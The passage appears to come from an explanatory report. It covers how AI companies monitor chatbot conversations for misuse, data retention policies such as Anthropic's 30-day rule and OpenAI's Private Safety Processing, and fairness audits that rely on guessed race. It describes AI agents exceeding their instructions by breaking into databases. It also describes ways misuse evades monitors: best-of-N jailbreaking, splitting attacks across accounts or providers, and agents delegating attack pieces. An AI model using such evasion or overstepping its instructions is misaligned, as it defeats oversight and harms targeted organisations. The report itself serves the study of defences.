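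The midterm data contains a milder, real example of a pattern that a single national percentage would not have revealed. People rarely asked Claude how to vote overall, but Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. A biased answer may matter most in those contests, since voters have few other sources of information.

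In 2024 Clio didn't support analysis by geography. Tamkin and colleagues list this restriction among the measures to prevent Clio's misuse against civil liberties. Anthropic has since published figures for the US as a whole, but false information about polling places in one county would still be hard to find in a national total.

### Harms that a larger sample won't reveal

Some harms stay hidden however many conversations the software reads, most clearly a single severe case. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful" for rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as one example of extreme misuse. If one person asks for help making a dangerous pathogen, k-means still has to put that conversation in a cluster, perhaps with students' questions about microbiology, and the cluster's description will be about those questions. Removing the minimum group size wouldn't reliably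 solve this, because the algorithm handles unusual topics poorly. A company that wants to catch such a request needs a classifier that checks each conversation as it happens, and someone with permission to open what it flags.

Harms to a particular victim are also hard to see, even when many people take part. Clio's privacy rules protect not just users but also groups as large as a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people, so summaries leave out information that could identify them. Suppose 300 people ask for fake reviews accusing the same bakery of food poisoning. Without the bakery's name, the cluster might be described as something like "Write negative reviews of food businesses", which hides the fact that all the requests target the same bakery. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures and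 organisations.

Aggregated reports can also hide users' intent. A forger may claim to be a receptionist. The model can also misread slang or sarcasm, so a group that uses code words may get an innocent summary. More privacy limits make these mistakes harder to correct, but full access to the text wouldn't eliminate them, because people can lie in the text itself.

The conversations also don't show what happened afterwards. A voter who gets the wrong address for a polling station may thank the chatbot and leave, so the conversation looks like a success even if the voter later arrives at a locked building. Pell's conversation doesn't show whether the pharmacy accepted her letter. To learn what happened, a company needs complaints, surveys or reports from places like pharmacies.

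Finally, each company sees only its own product. Tamkin and colleagues note that misuse may go unnoticed when someone spreads it across requests to different models. Pell could ask one company's chatbot to write the letter and another's to design the letterhead. Each request would then be counted as ordinary in that company's report, even if both companies kept every record and let their staff read it.

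## What is missed when records cannot be linked or kept?

Pell could hide her forgery by splitting it between two companies, or within one company that can't link her requests or doesn't keep them. Linkage matters most for tasks that someone breaks into harmless-looking requests, for operators with many accounts, and for people who get worse over weeks of chats.

### Requests that look harmless alone

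Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). System administrators routinely ask questions like these, but together they may point to an attack.

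Some invented numbers show how much linking records can add. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and planners are five times as likely as other users to ask each of four questions. If a user asks one of the questions, the chance that they are a planner rises to about 1 in 2,000, which is too low to justify a flag. If a monitor can link all four questions to one user, and the questions are independent of each other, the factors multiply to 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) and the chance rises to about 1 in 17.

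The questions wouldn't really be independent, since a security consultant might well ask all four, so the true chance would be lower. Even at 1 in 17, most of the people flagged would be innocent. Linkage gives a company good reason to review a case, but it doesn't replace the review.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking as an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A monitor that judged each request alone would mostly record refusals, so the safeguards would appear to be working well.

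AI agents also split up tasks as a normal way of working, so an attacker who uses them doesn't have to divide the work by hand to get past a monitor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation Anthropic had documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

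### One operator, many accounts

A code such as "user 7f3a" links only the records of one account, so Pell could defeat it by opening four accounts and requesting one letter from each. To connect the accounts, the company needs something they share, such as a payment card, a device, an internet address or an identical prompt. An analyst doesn't have to see the card number, because software can replace it with a code that is always the same for that card. But the company still has to collect and keep these details, and they identify people far more reliably than most of what users type.

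Links between accounts can also be wrong. Everyone in a university hall of residence may share one internet address, and a family may share a payment card. A monitor that treats each shared address as one operator would merge hundreds of students into one, and their combined activity could look suspicious.

When a login is stolen, the account's records mix the activity of its owner and the thief. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A monitor can detect abnormal behaviour only if it has some record of what is normal for that account.

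### A decline over several weeks

In both of those cases somebody is trying to misuse the system. A person whose mental health is deteriorating usually isn't hiding anything, but the evidence can be just as scattered. Here is an invented user who writes to a chatbot most evenings:

| Week | What he writes about | Concern score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleeping badly since he lost his job | 1 |
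| 3 | Turning down invitations from friends | 2 |
| 6 | Drinking alone most nights | 2 |
| 9 | Feeling like a burden to his sister | 3 |

If a monitor flags only conversations that score 4 or more, it never flags a user whose conversations all score lower, even if he is getting worse. Each thing he says is ordinary to tell a chatbot, and the decline shows only across conversations. A weekly total for all users can hide it too, because other users are recovering at the same time.

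The chatbot's contribution may also become clear only over time. One reply agreeing that his friends have been thoughtless is harmless, but forty such replies might help to isolate him.

How long the company keeps records matters more here than for most cyberattacks. If it deletes everything after 30 days, the entries from weeks 1 and 3 are gone by week 9. It could keep only the distress scores, the smallest record that would still reveal a decline. They take very little storage and leave out the sister, the drinking and the job. However, a weekly distress score for every account is in effect a mental health record, which is among the records many users would least want a company to have. Some scores would also be wrong, such as those of novelists writing about depressed characters.

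### From a total to a person

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

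OpenAI can count messages without linking them, but to count users it has to know which conversations belong to the same account. The weekly figure of 1.2 million also isn't enough to work out how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same people were in danger every week, the total for a year would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people every week, it would be 62 million (52 × 1.2 million). The true number must be between these, and to find it OpenAI would have to link accounts across weeks.

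A total like this shows that the problem is large enough to deserve serious work, and engineers can check whether a new model responds better to such conversations. But it doesn't identify the people who need help. A classifier can make the chatbot show a helpline number to whoever is typing, without any employee learning who that is. The company needs access to the user's identity before someone can call a parent, a doctor or the police.

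In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI's principles on these matters conflict. He wrote that conversations with AI may be among the most sensitive accounts people ever have, but that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of under-18s with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

Mistakes also do more harm once a company acts on individuals. If 0.15% of 800 million users are in danger, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 1.08 million of them and wrongly flag about 8 million other people. Only 12% of its flags would be right. An unnecessary helpline number is a small nuisance, but an unnecessary visit from the police could be frightening or dangerous. A company therefore needs much stronger evidence to contact someone than to change what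 the chatbot writes, and stronger evidence usually requires more detail and more history.

### Tumbler Ridge

A company that can identify a user still has to decide what to do with that information. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its systems for detecting violent misuse, and had banned it, according to a company statement quoted in The Standard. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, Fortune (2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company decided not to because the account's activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". It contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

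People inside OpenAI may have judged the evidence differently. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. A court may find otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued him and the company in September.

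Least privilege doesn't explain this failure. Employees could read the conversations, knew which account had produced them, and could ban it. They also knew enough to consider calling the police. The difficulty was deciding whether violent writing amounted to a plan, and how sure they had to be before reporting someone. Judging that threshold fairly also requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviews that lead to no violence, since a lower threshold would send police to some of those users too.

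After the ban, the attacker opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting. A ban can make detection harder because the person can open a new account, which starts with no history. If OpenAI had linked the two accounts, its staff would have had more conversations to consider and a reason to reopen the June decision, though they might still have decided the same way.

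### Zero data retention before June 2026

OpenAI kept records of the attacker's chats because it normally stores the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users. Many business customers instead have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses. These agreements are common among banks, hospitals and law firms. The customers usually connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API).

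By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. Safety software still checks each of their requests as it arrives. OpenAI then discards the text, so the software can't compare new requests with earlier ones.

Zero data retention has always had exceptions. Even for customers with this arrangement, Anthropic reserves the right to store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

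Zero retention protects customers' conversations from hackers and court preservation orders, as well as from curious employees. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because the company had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

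On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses using these models had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The terms for other models did not change. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that its classifiers can detect state espionage and campaigns to extort money with stolen data only by comparing many requests. In its June announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, it added that the data would help to identify and reduce false positives. Reducing them can also protect privacy, because a stranger may end up reading the work of an innocent customer whom a classifier flags by mistake.

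Under the June rule, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If the software flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

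Customers objected quickly. PYMNTS cites a report from 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models, partly because of the GDPR. The law requires a firm to justify storing personal data, though it doesn't ban a 30-day log outright. Many firms had also promised their clients that no outside company would keep such data.

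In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called the rule essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI committed to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that checking each interaction separately, as its existing checks did, misses some serious risks that appear only across several interactions.

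The system works roughly like this:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated software reads related interactions together and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, without any of the text.
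4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account.
5. The customer investigates in its own systems and can choose to share evidence with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

OpenAI's current rules for developers are less absolute than the August announcement. After notifying a customer in writing, the company may make a particular model ineligible for zero retention for that customer. Under one alternative, Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies therefore disagree less than the August headlines suggested. Anthropic required retention for everyone who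 used certain models, while OpenAI can require it for particular customers.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and released it in public beta on 23 November. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

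The customer stores the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for stolen logins and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into a database the user never asked them to touch. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team then opens the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards instead.

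Customers gain control but take on more work. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. In June, Anthropic wanted the data partly to reduce false positives. Under the new system, its staff can't read the conversations and it doesn't use them to train classifiers, so it has to learn about mistakes from its customers.

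For almost twelve weeks between the announcement and the beta, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This let them use the models without a safeguard that Anthropic had called essential in August. That may have been a reasonable risk if the eligible firms were well-known banks with good security teams. But it is still hard to reconcile with the August wording, and it suggests that the objections strongly influenced Anthropic's decision.

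### If the customer is the wrongdoer

The designs differ most in who can investigate.

| | Older zero retention | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The AI company doesn't; the customer may | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
| What does the software read? | One request at a time | Many requests together | Related requests together | A rolling window of requests |
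| Who sees an alert? | The AI company | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who investigates? | The customer, if it kept its own logs | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer, which reports back |
| What if the customer is the wrongdoer? | The company can act on flags for single requests | Anthropic can read the evidence and act | OpenAI can act, but without seeing the evidence | The alert goes to the wrongdoer |

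"The customer" may be a bank with 50,000 employees, so the last row covers several situations. If a thief has stolen an employee's login, the bank is the victim and probably the best investigator, because it can ask the employee whether she was working at three in the morning and Anthropic can't. If the employee is the wrongdoer, the bank's security team will usually want to catch her. Sending alerts to the customer works well in both cases, which are probably the most common ones among large regulated firms.

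Sending alerts to the customer works badly if the people who receive them are involved in the flagged activity, or if the whole company is a front. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could open the flagged conversations and decide for itself. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the first warning goes to the people it concerns, who could rewrite their prompts, move to another provider or report that they found nothing. The September announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would handle a dishonest report. Anthropic does have some protection because it chooses which organisations are eligible and its software still screens individual requests.

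Private Safety Processing leaves OpenAI in a better position, since it receives a signal of its own. A severe alert about hacking could still be triggered by a criminal or by a security firm testing its clients' defences with their permission. OpenAI can't tell which without the text, so it risks cutting off an innocent customer if it suspends the account, and giving a guilty one more time if it waits for an explanation. Honest customers have a reason to share their evidence, so a refusal might look suspicious, but a law firm may have to refuse because of its duties to clients. Safety Retention would let OpenAI's staff read what a suspect sends next, but OpenAI has to notify the customer first, and a guilty customer would presumably stop sending anything incriminating.

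Neither announcement explains how the software would link activity between customers. Suppose a thief steals logins from six companies and sends a sixth of an attack through each. Each company keeps its records under its own keys, so software that reads one company's storage can detect at most a sixth of the attack. OpenAI might notice six alerts of the same category in one week, if the pieces were suspicious enough to cause alerts. A central store like the one Anthropic created in June makes it much easier to compare activity across customers, which is an advantage of the rule that customers disliked.

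Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and protected hardware can give stronger guarantees than company policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

### Does this still count as zero retention?

OpenAI describes Private Safety Processing as compatible with zero retention, and Anthropic has promised "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Taken literally, both companies have a good case when the customer stores the data, because zero retention has only ever meant that the AI company doesn't keep it. The claim is harder to defend when the data is stored on OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI's current rules call that kind of storage Private Retention instead.

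*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a company's systems can still see data that its employees can't. To scan conversations, software that the AI company wrote has to decrypt and read them, wherever they are. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how this worked or published an independent audit of its design. The article argues for giving the provider no access to the data at all. That would give customers the strongest privacy, but the provider's software couldn't detect an attack spread over many requests.

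In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that any system that detects behaviour over time has to remember something. He thinks the companies disagree about how much original text the provider needs in addition to its alerts, rather than about privacy and monitoring. He considers OpenAI's design feasible but difficult to verify, and adds that under zero retention the customer has to do the investigating instead of the provider.

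Customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement are pleased with that division. Wells Fargo, for example, describes keeping custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic picked these comments for its own launch, so they show what some large buyers wanted but aren't evidence of whether the detection works. Neither company's announcement gives a true or false positive rate for linked monitoring or compares it with checking requests one at a time.

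People whose information is in the prompts may be slightly worse off under the new designs than under the older arrangement. If a bank's chatbot used zero retention and the bank kept no logs, a conversation about somebody's debts disappeared once the model answered. Under the new designs, it stays in the bank's cloud for some time, where a hacker could reach it or a court could demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI company could also reach such logs.

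## Can an audit find discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group?

An audit can't reliably find discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group. An auditor can guess people's race from their names and addresses, but wrong guesses can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. To find out which has happened, the auditor needs the self-reported race of at least some of those people.

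Even with every record kept and linked, an auditor can't measure racial discrimination if the records never contained anyone's race. To check whether a lending program treats Black and white applicants alike, an auditor compares the share of each group that gets a loan, which requires knowing every applicant's group and the decision they received. A program that isn't given race can still discriminate by using a postcode that is closely tied to race, but without race data the auditor can't measure the result. A gap in approval rates shows the auditor where to look, though it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups' incomes may differ.

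### Why the data is missing

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race and generally bars them from asking about it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that the ban on asking covers credit other than mortgages. Mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race. In the EU, the GDPR includes race, health, religion and political opinions among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions.

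The simplest remedy is a voluntary survey. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that US lenders may invite applicants to state their race if the answer is used only to check compliance and won't affect the application. But many people don't answer, and those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to.

Another option is a trusted third party that holds the sensitive field. The lender sends it a coded list of decisions, and it sends back approval rates by group, so the lender never learns anyone's race. Xin and colleagues consider this often more reliable than guessing, but the third party becomes an attractive target for hackers.

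Encrypted computation reduces the need for trust. In one method, an applicant's device splits the answer "yes, I belong to this group" (recorded as 1) into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 5,318 and −5,317. The lender gets one number and the auditor gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the approved applicants, and only the two sums together reveal how many group members got loans. The software can also add noise to the total, as in differential privacy, though this makes results for small groups less accurate. Somebody must still provide the information about group membership.

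### Guessing race from a name and address

When nobody has asked, US auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It works like this:

1. Look up the surname in census tables to find what share of people with that name belong to each group.
2. Look up the neighbourhood to find what share of each group's whole population lives there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

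For race r, surname s and area g, P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)P(g | r′), where the sum runs over all the groups r′.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's Black people and 4 in 100,000 of its white people. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so someone with this surname and address has a 27% chance of being Black (0.6 / 2.2), compared with 60% based on the surname alone.

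The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, because relatives often share a name and live near each other.

US regulators used such guesses in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. According to Chen and colleagues, BISG supported a $98 million fine against one large lender. Critics objected that the method appeared to exaggerate racial gaps.

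### How wrong guesses shrink a gap

Imagine a lender that approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. An auditor guesses who belongs where, and 85% of the people in each guessed group really belong to it. The measured rates are then:

- guessed group A: 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67%
- guessed group B: 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 70% = 53%

The 20-point gap looks like 14 points because each guessed group contains some members of the other. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1, where a and b are the shares of people in each guessed group who actually belong to it. Here that factor is 0.7, so an auditor who knows both shares can divide 14 by 0.7 to recover the 20 points.

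This correction works only if the guessing errors are unrelated to the outcome. Members of group A whom the auditor mistakes for B must have the same approval rate as the rest of group A, and likewise for group B. This is often false when the guesses are based on addresses, because where people live is related to their income and therefore to their chance of getting a loan.

### How wrong guesses exaggerate a gap

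Chen and colleagues give an extreme example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assumes that everyone in the rich neighbourhood belongs to A and everyone in the poor one to B measures rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

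The shrinking formula would have predicted a measured gap of 16 points instead of 100. It fails because the members of B whom the auditor mistakes for A are exactly the ones who got loans.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race. They guessed race from location alone. When they assigned people to a group only if its probability passed a threshold, they overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and excluded 63% of applicants. When they counted each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities, they understated the gaps.

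Xin and colleagues found both effects in one dataset. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race was on the electoral roll, to average car insurance premiums by age, gender and ZIP code. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address. They were right about 73.9% of the people they guessed to be Black and 86.1% of those they guessed to be white.

Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Using guessed race, the researchers measured a gap of $3.42, although the mixing of groups alone would have shrunk it to $1.71. After they adjusted for age, gender and local economic conditions, the gap was still too large, at $2.27 with guessed race compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. Premiums in this study varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so errors tied to address probably mattered more than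 they would for a lender that also considers income.

An auditor with only guesses can't tell which effect is stronger. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxy information generally can't identify the true gap, so an auditor can honestly report only a range. That range can be wide. In the earlier example, the measured rates were 67% for A and 53% for B. Suppose each guessed group has 100 people, 15 of them misplaced. If all the misplaced members of A got loans and all the misplaced members of B didn't, the true rates are 82% for A and 38% for B. If all the misplaced members of B got loans and all the misplaced members of A didn't, the true rates are 52% for A and 68% for B, so B did better. Neither extreme is likely, but the guesses alone can't rule them out.

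### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta runs one of the largest deployed systems that rely on guesses about people's race. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the settlement that led to it. The department had alleged that Meta's software showed housing ads to an audience whose makeup by sex and race differed from that of the people eligible to see them. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow the difference.

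"Variance" here means half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's views. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but the views split 40% to 60%, the variance is 10%. When one group sees too little of an ad, the system changes the ad's bids in the auctions that decide who sees it.

Meta (2023) explains that the system works from group totals with added noise and has no access to any individual's age, gender or estimated race. Meta takes gender from what users report about themselves and estimates race using BISG.

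*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views. The variance must be under 10% for 91.7% of these ads by gender and for 81% by estimated race. If Meta's guesses had the same errors as in the 85% example, an ad with a true racial variance of 14% would have a measured variance just under 10% and count as a success.

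An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks compliance. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the share of ads within the limits from aggregated data that Meta supplied, and found a zero per cent difference from Meta's own figures. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. But Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check whether the totals themselves are accurate.

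Imana and colleagues had no inside access either, but they bought ads and ran each one with and without the system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They add that the targets count views rather than people, so Meta could meet them by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users. Neither problem would appear in Guidehouse's recalculation, since the firm receives no information on costs or the number of people reached.

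### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts turn guests away because of the guests' race. Its Project Lighthouse estimates the race that others perceive from a guest's first name and profile photo. This suits the question better than BISG would, because a host who discriminates acts on perceived race.

Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports results for a random sample of 750,000 US booking requests from 2021. Guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts, those perceived as Latino or Asian in 93.4%, and those perceived as white in 94.1%. Attempts by guests perceived as Black therefore failed nearly one and a half times as often as attempts by guests perceived as white (8.6% against 5.9%).

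Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) states that the company analyses trends in aggregate and doesn't associate perceived race with specific people or accounts. By December 2024 the gap between Black and white guests had halved, according to *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination* (2024), the trade association VRMA's summary of a Bloomberg report. These are Airbnb's own measurements, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from its efforts against discrimination.

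### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that screens applicants with certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The summary gives each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, though the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

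For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116. Of those, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so published totals can reveal possible discrimination.

However, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

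Guessing people's missing group labels could also hide a problem. True selection rates of 70% and 50% give a ratio of 0.71. If the guesses were 80% correct for each group and the errors were unrelated to the outcome, the measured rates would be 66% and 54%, and the ratio would rise to 0.82.

The law also lets auditors leave out the ratios of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This limit grows with the sample, unlike a fixed minimum of 50 or 100 people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, it could exclude a group of 1,999, which is far larger than the minimum group size privacy requires. In practice, the rule often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

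An employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator.

New York City's enforcement agency missed many potential problems that were visible in the published summaries of companies' audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies. The city agency had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. More access wouldn't have fixed the agency's failure to spot them. The agency has agreed to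 most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### The EU's rule on sensitive data

By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows companies, in exceptional cases, to use the sensitive data itself. This permission originally covered only the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. From 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to organisations that use such systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models.

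Under the new Article 4a, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents that access.
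- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but the legislators restored the stricter wording. The EU's data protection authorities had asked them to do so. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), still counts the treatment of sensitive data among the safeguards that the new law weakens or complicates.

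The ban on access by other parties makes outside checks harder. Read literally, it would stop a company from using this permission to give applicants' race to a trusted third party or an independent auditor. The company would have to run the test itself and share only the totals. Because of the deletion rule, an auditor who arrives after the company has corrected a bias may be unable to repeat the test. For the systems that the 2026 amendment added, the law permits but does not require companies to look for bias.

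## Do these limits stop personal data from leaking?

These limits make leaks less likely but don't rule them out. A text without names can still identify someone, and models told to omit private information sometimes include it anyway. Publishing only information about groups of conversations is safer, but researchers got a test copy of Clio to reveal individuals' illnesses by planting conversations around theirs. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on leaks, but the same limit hides individual cases from a monitor.

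### AOL and Netflix

In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Within days, reporters from *The New York Times* had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for people who shared her surname and for services in her town.

Netflix released about 100 million film ratings in the same year, also without names. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some subscribers by comparing their ratings with public reviews on IMDb.

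Both companies removed the names but kept each person's records linked. No single search or rating identified anyone, but the combination was often unique.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

People tell chatbots far more than they tell search engines. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. Their job is to improve the product, for instance by making ChatGPT less sycophantic, not to look for misuse. But they see the text without the username, which is the kind of access a company might give a monitor.

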